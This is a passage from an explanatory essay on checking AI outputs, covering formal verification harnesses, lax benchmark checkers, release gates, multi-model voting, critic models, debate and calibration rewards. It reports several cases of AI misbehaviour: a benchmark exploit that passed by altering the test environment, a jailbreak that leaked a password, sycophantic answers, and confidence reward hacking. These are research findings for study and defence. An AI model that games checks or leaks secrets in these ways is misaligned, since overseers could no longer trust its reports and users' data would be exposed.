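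In 29 of the verified libraries, the harnesses used on average only 22.1 percent of the functions available to other programs. For cJSON, which reads a common data format, the share was 6.5 percent. A programmer who saw the label "verified" and called one of the other functions would have no guarantee about it. Lim and colleagues built harnesses that try any permitted sequence of calls and reach 89.3 percent of the functions on average. These harnesses are harder to verify because a proof has to cover sequences of any length. Lim and colleagues have released them as challenges for others to prove.

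### The specification gap

A check's specification gap is the difference between what it tests and what someone wanted. For example, a payroll program could pay everybody nothing without ever crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers mistakes like this, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. These mistakes rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, so a program proven not to crash can still contain them.

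A fuller specification narrows the gap but can contain mistakes. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a collection of programming tasks with formal specifications, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. The team that built CLEVER had accepted all of these. The specifications are only arguably wrong because an ordinary-language description can have several defensible formal readings. A proof checker can't close the gap for the same reason, as it has no access to which reading the person who wrote the description had in mind.

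The gap is smallest where the requirement is short and many people understand it. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles's proof of it ran to 129 pages. When Anthropic had Claude turn a proof into a form that Lean could check, a separate comparison confirmed that the theorem Claude had proved was the intended one. That comparison involved only one short statement, however long the proof, whereas few requirements for business software fit on one line.

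### Running a program against tests

Developers test most software rather than proving it correct. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. This takes little effort and can check behavior that nobody has formally specified. But passing a test is evidence only about the inputs tried, and the comparison may be much less strict than it looks.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited the official checkers of six benchmarks for AI agents to measure how loose they are. They built solutions they knew were wrong, for instance by removing a step from a correct one, and ran them through the checkers. In Agents' Last Exam, a set of difficult professional tasks, 27 of the 82 checkers they audited accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. They confirmed these defects by running an example. Including suspected defects they couldn't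 confirm this way would raise the count to 62.

One task was to write a script for a survival analysis, a statistical study of how long patients or other subjects last before some event. The checker searched the script's text for five patterns without running it, and passed a solution whose survival times were random numbers. Another checker compared five totals from a transaction database but didn't check who had made the transactions, so it gave full marks when every transaction belonged to an "unknown customer". An agent that did nothing got full marks on 23 of 146 customer-service tasks in another benchmark.

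Experts wrote many of these checkers, and researchers use them to rank the leading models, so a company's own tests are unlikely to be better. Of the 158 suspected defects that survived review in Agents' Last Exam, 91 made a checker too lenient and only 29 made it too strict.

Checkers that models write tend instead to be too strict. Zhang and colleagues had a coding agent write checkers from task descriptions alone, with no solutions to test them on. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the checkers from their best method rejected 97 percent of attempts that did nothing and 89 percent of damaged solutions, but accepted only 45 percent of the correct reference solutions. An organization that replaced lenient tests with these checkers would let fewer errors through but reject more than half of the correct work.

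### Fixed rules

A fixed rule tests for something that needs no interpretation, such as whether a date falls within a deadline or a total stays under a limit. Running one takes almost no compute, but deciding which requirements a rule can settle is difficult. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, two timestamps show whether it disclosed in time. Deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment, and a program that only looked for a mention of a conflict would approve disclosures that nobody had assessed.

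In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether four language models from three companies could sort 832 requirements into these two groups. On obvious cases, their agreement was between 0.92 and 0.99, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on requirements from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance.

Choosing the most cautious model doesn't solve the problem. GPT-4o was cautious on regulatory text, where it classed 74 percent of the checkable requirements as matters of judgment. On the operating rules of an AI agent that handles loans, it made the opposite mistake and called 71 percent of the matters of judgment checkable. Requiring all four models to agree worked well on regulatory text, where 97 percent of the requirements they unanimously called checkable were checkable. On the agent's rules, the figure was 83 percent, because the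 models tended to make the same mistake.

One of those rules forbids the agent from setting the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program that checked this field would show only what the agent recorded, not whether the customer consented, because the agent fills in the field itself.

Rhodes's remedy is to write the check and then test how it behaves. The check has to read only data that the agent cannot write, change its result when that data changes, and keep its result when software rewords the record. This screened out five of the seven rules that the models had wrongly agreed were checkable, but it automated fewer checks, 27 percent compared with 56 percent for a unanimous vote. Of the rules it let through, 15 percent still needed judgment.

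The results give only a rough idea of how often models make this mistake, because the four models are old, the agent's rules included only 24 matters of judgment, and a model supplied the classifications treated as correct for most of the regulatory text. But a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added did worse than any of the four, classifying 92 percent of the judgment matters in the agent's rules as checkable. Anyone who lets a model decide which requirements to automate should expect some matters of judgment to become fixed rules without anybody noticing.

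### Sources and measurements

The simplest check on a citation is to search the source for the quoted passage, which requires no judgment and no model. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) applied this check to summaries and comparisons of real fund documents and found that 7 to 8 percent of the cited passages were not in the document. The check had to be fixed first, because a fifth of the apparent failures came from converting the files to another format.

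Even if the passage is there, it may not support the claim, and a reader or another model has to judge whether it does. The source may also be wrong. Ahuja scored models against an answer key in which one entry put a client in the wrong legal category. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third got a perfect score because it made the same mistake as the key. The study's figures passed every automated check, and Ahuja found the error only because a result looked implausible.

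Measurement checks an output against the thing it describes instead of against a document. In self-driving laboratories, a robot carries out the experiment that a program proposes, and instruments record what happens. Someone still has to interpret the readings. Ding and colleagues recount the case of A-Lab, which made dozens of inorganic compounds before other scientists questioned how it had identified them. Measurement also uses materials and takes time, and it often comes too late to stop a bad output, just as people can score a forecast against events only after they have relied on it. The warehouse owner can limit the damage by trying forty lamps before buying four hundred.

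Checks become less common as claims become more open-ended. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process. Code was public for 83 percent of them, so an outsider could at least try to run it. The random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a particular run were public for only 38 percent. The same share had a reported method of checking that their findings were new, and no comparable test exists for whether a finding matters.

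Nine of the systems fed their results back into further research without a person involved. Seven of those only reran their experiments mechanically, and one claimed to validate its results but had no outside check. The only one whose results were tested externally while it was working predates agents built on large language models. The sample is small, and two people who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files. The pattern still fits the warehouse report, in which software can redo the arithmetic but has nothing to compare the recommendation with.

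### What checking costs

Ahuja's main argument is that whether a tool is worth using can depend more on the work of checking its output than on how often it is wrong. The study ran four models on six kinds of financial paperwork in three set-ups and estimated how much of the output a person would have to review to leave no more than 1 percent of it wrong.

In the plain set-up, models got 96.2 percent of items right, but a reviewer still had to check everything because nothing indicated which items were wrong. In another set-up, the models had to cite a source and state their confidence for each item. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 94.8 percent, but a reviewer could start with the least confident answers and stop after checking 49 percent of all answers. Having the models also review their own work reduced that share to 44 percent but took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up. Ahuja writes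 that only the set-up with self-review broke the 1 percent limit, but the counts hardly differ. It stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 cases, and the one without self-review did so in 17.

How much time is saved by reviewing only some items depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to do an item by hand and eight to check it. Reviewing everything saves two minutes per item, while reviewing 49 percent of items saves an average of about six. If checking takes only one minute, the savings are 9 and 9.5 minutes, so the share reviewed hardly matters. In either case, raising the model's accuracy from 96 to 98 percent saves no time if the clerk still has to check everything.

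A model's stated confidence is also a self-assessment, and it is least useful where outside checks are weakest. On summaries of real filings, it separated right claims from wrong ones barely better than chance. If no reviewer is available, the system must either hold back the 49 percent or release it unchecked.

### Blocking an output automatically

An automatic release gate is software that checks a model's output before it reaches its destination, such as a database, a website or a customer. If the output passes, the software sends it on. If not, the software can discard it, ask the model to try again or pass it to a person. A gate for the warehouse report could recompute the saving, search the data sheet for "50,000 hours" and apply the three-year limit, then hold the report if any of these checks failed. A rule that no article may quote a document dated later than the article could have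 stopped the false passage about Savage, if the software had both dates and someone had thought of the rule.

The check itself will sometimes break. When it does, a gate that fails open lets every output through unchecked, while a gate that fails closed treats a missing file or a crashed check as a failure and holds the output. In Rhodes's design, a check that lacks the data it needs sends the case to a judge instead of approving it.

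Retrying is riskier than it seems. Take the earlier model that makes only systematic errors and always gets the same 20 percent of its tasks wrong, and suppose that a gate passes all its right answers and 10 percent of its wrong ones. If each task gets one attempt, the share of released answers that are right is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 98 percent.

Now let the model try up to ten times, with a differently worded wrong answer each time and an independent 10 percent chance that it slips through. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, and the share of released answers that are right falls to

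0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.65) ≈ 86 percent.

If a test accepts some wrong answers, each retry gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. Training a model against such a test is worse, since the model can learn to produce the wrong answers that the test accepts. A sound proof checker avoids this problem because it accepts no invalid proof, however many the model submits.

A gate also has to be something the model can't alter. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100 percent on three well-known benchmarks without solving any task. The benchmarks ran their tests in an environment that the agent could alter and treated the results as valid.

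Nobody has to read each output, but people must decide beforehand what counts as correct, which sources to trust, how many good outputs they are willing to lose to stop a bad one, and what happens to the outputs that the gate holds. In the warehouse example, the owner must either decide beforehand that a three-year payback is reason enough to replace the lamps or keep recommendations out of the automatic process.

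Someone also has to read the specification. Lim and colleagues used software to generate their new harnesses, then reviewed each one by hand against the library's documentation. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two widely used encryption libraries, because each has more than 2,000 functions and a harness for either would have been too long to review properly.

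## Can a second AI stand in for a human critic?

In adversarial review, a second model or person looks for faults in an output. A reviewing model is the closest automatic equivalent of a human reader because it can raise problems that nobody thought to write a test for. No ordinary program can work out whether the owner should replace the warehouse's lamps, but a second model could read the report and point out that the answer depends on when the lease runs out.

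In Tsui's experiments, models caught more planted errors when the text seemed to be someone else's, which suggests that a separate reviewer helps. But they still caught few of the errors that models had actually made, so a second model helps mainly if it makes different mistakes from the first.

### Several checkers that must approve

In one design, a model called the generator writes an answer, and several models called checkers separately read it and vote on whether it is acceptable. If enough of them approve, the software releases the answer. If not, the software discards it and the generator starts again from scratch.

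Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested this with six checkers on two tasks that small, older models often failed. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a math problem, a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer, and the model then gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. In the second, an attack prompt got a customer-service bot to reveal a password in 11 of 50 trials. The checkers reduced the failure rate among released answers from 62 to 15.6 percent on the math task and from 22 to 3.2 percent on the password task. On the math task, the system discarded more than half of the generator's answers, and each released answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

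The individual checkers were unreliable. On the math problem, each approved 73 percent of right answers and 21 percent of wrong ones, but voting widens that difference. If three of six must approve, a right answer passes 95 percent of the time and a wrong one about 10.6 percent, so the share of released answers that are wrong is

0.62 × 0.106 / (0.62 × 0.106 + 0.38 × 0.95) ≈ 15 percent.

Watts and Sokol probably required three approvals, not the four they report. Their formula gives about 4 percent with four approvals, while using three reproduces their predictions and comes close to their results on both tasks.

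A larger and stricter vote lowers the predicted failure rate further. Watts and Sokol estimate that reducing it to one in a trillion would cost 41 to 160 times as much as an unchecked answer, depending on the task and estimation method. Those estimates extrapolate from 50 or 100 sample answers per task. They also assume that some good answer is more likely to win a checker's approval than any bad one, which Watts and Sokol acknowledge nobody can fully guarantee.

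Requiring more checkers to agree makes things worse when they are more likely to approve a bad answer than a good one. Suppose a generator writes good answers 99 percent of the time and the same persuasive bad answer the other 1 percent. Each checker independently approves a good answer 90 percent of the time and the bad one 99 percent of the time. If fifty checkers must all approve, a good answer passes only 0.5 percent of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005), while the bad one passes 61 percent of the time. More than half of the released answers would then be the bad one.

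### A critic that lists faults

Unlike a vote, a critic model writes out what is wrong with an output, so that the generator, another program or a person can deal with each fault.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained such a critic for computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The critic reviewed such code, people rated its reviews, and OpenAI trained it to write reviews that would be rated highly. On ChatGPT's own bugs, people preferred the critic's reviews to those of human contractors in 63 percent of cases. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms.

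False alarms do more damage when no person is there to dismiss them. *SoundnessBench* (2026) measures how well models can distinguish research proposals that experts judged sound from those they judged unsound. With a standard prompt, the open model Llama 3.3 70B recognized every sound proposal but only 5.4 percent of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognized 55.6 percent of the unsound proposals but only 74.4 percent of the sound ones.

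If 100 of 1,000 proposals were unsound, the lenient version would catch about 5 of them. The harsh version would catch about 56, but it would also object to about 230 sound ones, so four out of five of its objections would be mistaken. A generator that acted on every objection would spend most of its effort repairing sound proposals, and some of those repairs would do harm. Llama 3.3 is an old model, and a better critic would raise fewer false alarms for each fault it caught, but someone would still have to decide how many to accept.

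### Two debaters and a judge

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method for questions that the models can answer better than the judge can. Two models give different answers to a question, then take turns making short statements to defend their own answer or attack the other's. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winning model.

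The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. A debater with a false answer must keep its whole account consistent, while its opponent only has to point out one flaw. If one debater argued for replacing all 400 lamps, the other could reply that the lease ends in the spring. The judge could then check the lease instead of redoing the analysis.

In a small demonstration, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4 percent with randomly chosen pixels and 88.9 percent when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns revealing them.

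Researchers began testing debate with language models once the models could argue well enough. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about short stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Only the debaters could read the story, and software marked which of their quotations really appeared in it. After a debate, model judges chose correctly 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent without one, and human judges 88 percent, compared with 60.

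Debate's advantage was less consistent when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, code and logic. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On the other tasks the results were mixed, and the judge sometimes did as well by answering alone. Debate still beat a single adviser on every kind of task when the adviser had to argue for a randomly chosen answer.

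Training seems to help for a similar reason. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained to win. Training a lone advocate to be persuasive brought no such improvement, so persuasive skill apparently helps judges more when the advocate has an opponent.

Debate still needs a judge. The most accurate judges in the story experiment were people, and an unattended system has none. A model can take their place, but the outcome then depends on whether it can tell a good argument from a bad one. If both debaters and the judge share a misconception, neither debater is likely to challenge it, and the judge is unlikely to notice that they haven't.

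### Nine judges with two votes

An obvious response to an unreliable judge or checker is to use more of them. If each checker misses an error with probability *m*, and the misses are independent, all *k* checkers miss it with probability *m*ᵏ. For nine checkers that each miss 30 percent of errors, that is 0.3⁹, or about 2 in 100,000. But if any one checker can veto an output, and each independently objects to 10 percent of good outputs, the panel will reject 61 percent of good outputs. A majority vote avoids most of these false rejections, and it also becomes more accurate as the panel grows if the voters are independent and each is right more often than not.

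Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether real models are independent enough for this to work. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people who had already judged each pair counted as correct. Each model was wrong on 28 to 36 percent of the pairs. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong together on about one pair in 25,000. They were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000.

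Errors that several models make on the same items are correlated errors. Kohli measured the correlation between each pair of judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges fail on exactly the same items. The average, ρ, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

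As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. At this level of correlation, a panel of a thousand judges would have fewer than 2.6 effective votes.

The table shows results on this test, called MNLI, and two related ones. The last column is Kohli's estimate of how the same judges would perform if they erred independently on items of similar difficulty.

| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges |
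|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | about 94% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | about 92% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | about 96% |

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped the panel only a little. Even methods that used the right answers to weight each judge's vote closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's actual result and the result expected if the judges were independent.

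Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it seems. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9 percent of them. If their errors had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. A system that released every unanimous verdict without further review would have been wrong about one time in eleven.

Comparing the panel with the best single judge favors the single judge, because nobody knows which judge is best until they have the answers. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. On MNLI, the average judge was right only 67.5 percent of the time, so someone picking a judge blindly would have done better with the panel. The right answers are also debatable, since they record majority opinion on sentences that people often read differently. Some of the models' shared errors may come from reading "contradiction"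 more broadly than most people do. They applied that label too readily in about half of the cases in which all nine were wrong. If every model shares a reading that most people reject, that is still a systematic error in a system that is supposed to do what people want.

Voting also did worse than the best model on a test of specialist knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions without internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.905 and the weakest model 0.577, while a vote of all 15 scored 0.843. Voting can fail when only a few models know a rule, because the others can outvote them.

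In the free-text answers, no model scored above 0.45 for correctness, and only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were the right ones. Models whose answers scored higher for relevance tended to score lower for correctness. This suggests that a reviewing model that judged answers by whether they seemed to address the question would often have approved wrong ones.

### Where shared errors come from

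Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so buying the generator and the checker from different companies removes only some of what they have in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists other shared influences on models that write, defend and attack software: common ancestors, similar training methods, and the tools and instructions through which a team runs them. Standards for independent verification require the checker to come from a separate organization with its own staff and budget, but two organizations could meet that requirement while running the same model.

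Independence should therefore be measured for each particular pair of author and checker. Ghanem starts from a 1980s finding that programs written by separate teams tended to fail on the same inputs, because some problems are hard for everyone.

Take a team whose coding tasks are half easy and half hard. The builder makes an error on 2 percent of easy tasks and 18 percent of hard ones, or 10 percent on average. The checker misses 10 percent of errors on easy tasks and 70 percent on hard ones, or 40 percent on average. Multiplying the averages suggests that 4 percent of tasks will end with an undetected error. The true share is

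0.5 × 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.70 = 6.4 percent,

because most errors occur where the checker is weakest. The difference of 2.4 points is the covariance between the builder's error rate and the checker's miss rate. Ghanem argues that two models with similar training will have a larger covariance than the difficulty of the tasks alone would produce, since a pattern that one model tends to write is one that the other tends to find normal.

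To measure this, a team can run the checker on the builder's own errors and on errors from an unrelated source, then divide the first miss rate by the second. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the checker is especially bad at catching this builder's mistakes. In the example, the checker misses 64 percent of the builder's errors and would miss 40 percent of errors spread evenly over the tasks, so the ratio is 1.6. But if the errors from the unrelated source are easier to notice, as many of Tsui's planted ones were, the ratio will exceed 1 even for an independent checker.

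Ghanem recommends adding other kinds of checks. A proof checker or a program that scans for a known type of flaw does not learn what normal code looks like, so among the flaws it covers, it isn't especially likely to miss the ones language models tend to make. A different model can also help, to the extent that its measured errors differ from those of the first. None of these checks closes the specification gap, because they all take the specification as given.

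There is direct evidence that pairs of models share errors. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues' finding that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. Ghanem presents the larger claim, that models which build, defend and attack the same software will fail together, as an untested hypothesis.

### When another check changes the verdict

Running a program gives a different kind of evidence from reading it. In Shu's *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), seven models wrote solutions to 463 programming problems, and seven other models judged the 3,241 solutions by reading them. The majority was right 82.44 percent of the time. Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the problem's tests.

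In one case, a solution had to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. For numbers of two or more digits, it used the formula 18 × 10ⁿ⁻², which is correct. For n = 2, ten numbers start with 1 and nine end with 1, but 11 is counted twice, so the total is 18. The panel rejected the solution by four votes to three, and one judge produced a mistaken derivation. The solution then passed the test run, which reversed the verdict. A judge that only reads can find a wrong derivation as convincing as a right one, but a wrong derivation doesn't change what the program outputs.

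Replacing one vote out of seven can change the result only if the vote was four to three, as it was for 16.2 percent of the solutions. When Shu replaced a randomly chosen judge, accuracy on those solutions rose by 11.2 points, which raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points. The number of effective votes did not measurably change, so someone who used only Kohli's formula would have concluded that the test run added nothing.

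Replacing a judge from the majority side raised overall accuracy further, to 85.62 percent, because the test run then decided every close case. But the test run alone was right 87.60 percent of the time. In 370 of the panel's 569 errors, at least five judges agreed, so one more vote could not have changed the result. A check that is more accurate than the panel should therefore decide the cases it covers, and the models can review the rest.

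The experiment somewhat favors the test run. It defined a correct solution as one that passed the full set of tests, so running some of those tests could never reject a correct solution. Many outputs also have no tests, and the only different kind of check may be an expert's review or a physical measurement. It makes sense to use that check on close votes, where the panel is most often wrong. But by Shu's figures, nearly two-thirds of the errors are elsewhere, and an organization that sends its experts only split decisions will never find them. Checking a random sample of unanimous decisions would at least show how common errors are among them.

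### How well models judge research

A research proposal can't be tested until someone carries it out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them, four to each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher strongly preferred one proposal to the other. Other researchers' scores matched that preference 77 percent of the time.

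Guessing would match it half the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models tested, matched it 60 percent of the time. Chance could explain the results of all the others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the models' failures had little to do with research. Changing the order of the two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18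 pairs rose by 17 points. A company could fix that fault in an afternoon, but it would need human judgments to compare with in order to notice it.

The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, who may be mistaken. Before discussing the proposals with each other, they agreed on which was better only 53 percent of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have succeeded. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 could give a considered opinion, because the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 wrote little before answering and could not search the web. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction.

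*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), which used older models, found a smaller gap in the same direction. GPT-4.1's ranking of research proposals had a correlation of 0.42 with a human panel's ranking, compared with 0.57 for a single human reviewer's. GPT-4.1's scores were close to the panel's on average, which shows that a model can seem well calibrated and still put the proposals in the wrong order.

Models do much better when they can test their ideas by experiment. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem in AI development and let them design experiments, see the results and design the next ones, while a separate agent wrote the code. On eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, though the estimate is uncertain enough that its real advantage could be small. The tasks differ too much from TASTE's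 for a direct comparison. Still, a researcher can learn things from a failed experiment that they can't learn from another opinion, and a panel of reviewing models can offer only opinions.

### What surviving an attack shows

If a critic finds no fault in an output, either there is no fault or the critic missed it. Suppose that 20 percent of a model's claims are wrong, and that a critic misses 30 percent of wrong claims and objects to 10 percent of right ones. Among the claims that survive, the share that is wrong is

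0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 7.7 percent.

The first critic's attack cut the error rate by more than half, to 7.7 percent. A second critic with the same rates and independent mistakes would lower it to 2.7 percent. If the second critic made the same mistakes as the first, the error rate would stay at 7.7 percent, though the record would list the claims as having survived two attacks.

The calculation requires the critic's miss rate, which in practice people know only if they have tested the critic on known errors. The miss rate also depends on how thoroughly the critic checks, and a model told to find faults may only comment on the wording.

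In an economics example from *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 developed a scheme of payments to discourage students and teachers from gaming grades, and OpenAI's Codex tried to break its proofs. Koren sorted through the objections and ran numerical simulations. The exchange exposed three false claims, including one that the payments would balance. This improved on a single pass, in which one model wrote a polished proof that nothing outside it had tested. Yet Koren labels all the surviving mathematics as unverified. Codex had failed to break it, but no proof checker had confirmed each step.

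A successful attack can be much more conclusive than a failed one. If a critic supplies an input that crashes a program, anyone can confirm the crash by running the program on that input, so the critic's reliability no longer matters. This is why adversarial review has worked so well in computer security. Ghanem recounts a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems searched open-source software for flaws with no human help. They found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted, and 18 real ones that nobody had known about. Nobody could tell how many real flaws they missed, because only the number of planted flaws was known.

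## What does it change to put a system's claims on record?

Recording a claim makes it possible to check it later against what happened. For some claims, this is a better test than a reviewing model's assessment on the day it reads them. If the warehouse report predicts a saving, the electricity meter will eventually show whether the prediction was right, provided that someone recorded it specifically enough for a meter reading to prove it wrong.

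Most companies that run AI systems already keep an activity log. For the warehouse report, it might show that the model opened the data sheet at 14:02, ran a calculation at 14:03 and sent the report at 14:05. This helps an investigator reconstruct what happened, but nothing that the lamps do later could prove any of it wrong. A logged commitment looks more like this:

> February 20: The forty new lamps will use at least 380 kilowatt-hours less in March than forty old lamps in the same building. Confidence in this claim is 80 percent. Readings from two submeters will settle the claim, which is void if either meter fails. If the claim is wrong, the order for the other 360 lamps stops.

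The entry has a definite claim, a stated confidence, a date, a rule for settling the claim and a consequence. A vaguer claim, such as "energy use will fall", would fit almost any result. The stated confidence lets the owner tell a near-certainty from a guess. The date shows that the claim came before the meter readings, and the settling rule prevents an argument in April about whether a broken meter counts. The consequence applies to the lamp order rather than the model because it is doubtful that a claim from one session can bind a model in the next.

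Records of this kind are rare even for claims that someone could check today. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the memories AI agents store between sessions don't separate validated claims from speculation. They propose storing each claim with its evidence, the conditions under which it holds and the name of whoever checked it.

### A score that rewards honest confidence

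One outcome cannot show that a 70 percent forecast was wrong. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that such forecasts are calibrated only in aggregate, meaning that about 30 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance should fail to happen. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts and a way to score them.

The most common score is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses as the score of an unskilled forecaster.

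Suppose a system believes that a claim has a 70 percent chance of being true, but reports 95 percent in order to sound authoritative. Its expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.2725.

If it had reported 70 percent, the expected penalty would have been

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21.

By exaggerating, the system does worse than if it had shrugged and said 50 percent. In general, a system that believes p and reports q has an expected penalty of

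p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first part comes from the event's uncertainty, and the system can't reduce it by changing its report. The second is the square of the exaggeration, so the best report is always q = p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Some reasonable-looking rules lack it, such as one whose penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Under that rule, a system that believed an event was 70 percent likely would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70 percent but only 0.30 for reporting 100 percent, so it would do best to exaggerate as much as possible.

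Even with a proper score, a system can get a nearly perfect average by recording only easy, useless claims, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow. Scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions, and someone other than the forecaster has to choose the questions.

### Training on the score

Developers can use such scores to train a model as well as to grade it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to the same question, software gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by guessing, even in a confident tone.

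Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025) had a model state its confidence along with each answer, and subtracted the Brier penalty from the usual reward. A right answer at 90 percent confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90 percent earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10 percent earns −0.01. They trained a small model on HotpotQA questions, and removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer from two-thirds of them so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

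With the usual reward, the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points. With the combined reward, the gap was 3 points, and accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1 percent compared with 63.0 for the usual reward. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 40 points before training. Training with the usual reward increased it to 46, while the combined reward reduced it to 21, which is still a large gap for anyone relying on the model's stated confidence.

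A model can also be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 62 percent of the time and assigns 62 percent confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to hold back. Given one right and one wrong answer to the HotpotQA questions, the newly trained model assigned higher confidence to the right one about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

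The reward needs to include correctness as well as the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that is 70 percent sure of its best answer has an expected loss of 0.21, but it loses nothing if it gives a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that models trained on ordinary datasets can learn to do it on some questions. Adding 1 for a right answer raises the expected reward for the best answer to 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49, while a deliberate error still earns 0. The Brier penalty also can't be weighted too heavily. If it counted double, the best answer of a model that was 40 percent sure would have an expected reward of 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08, and the model would again do better by being wrong on purpose.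 *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found a milder version of the problem in forecasting, where accuracy improved more when the reward combined correctness with the Brier score than with the Brier score alone.

### Forecasts that events can contradict

The HotpotQA experiment needed an answer key that people had written, but forecasts can be checked against later events, even on questions that nobody could have answered at the time. This makes forecasting the clearest case in which a claim can be shown to be wrong without a reader objecting.

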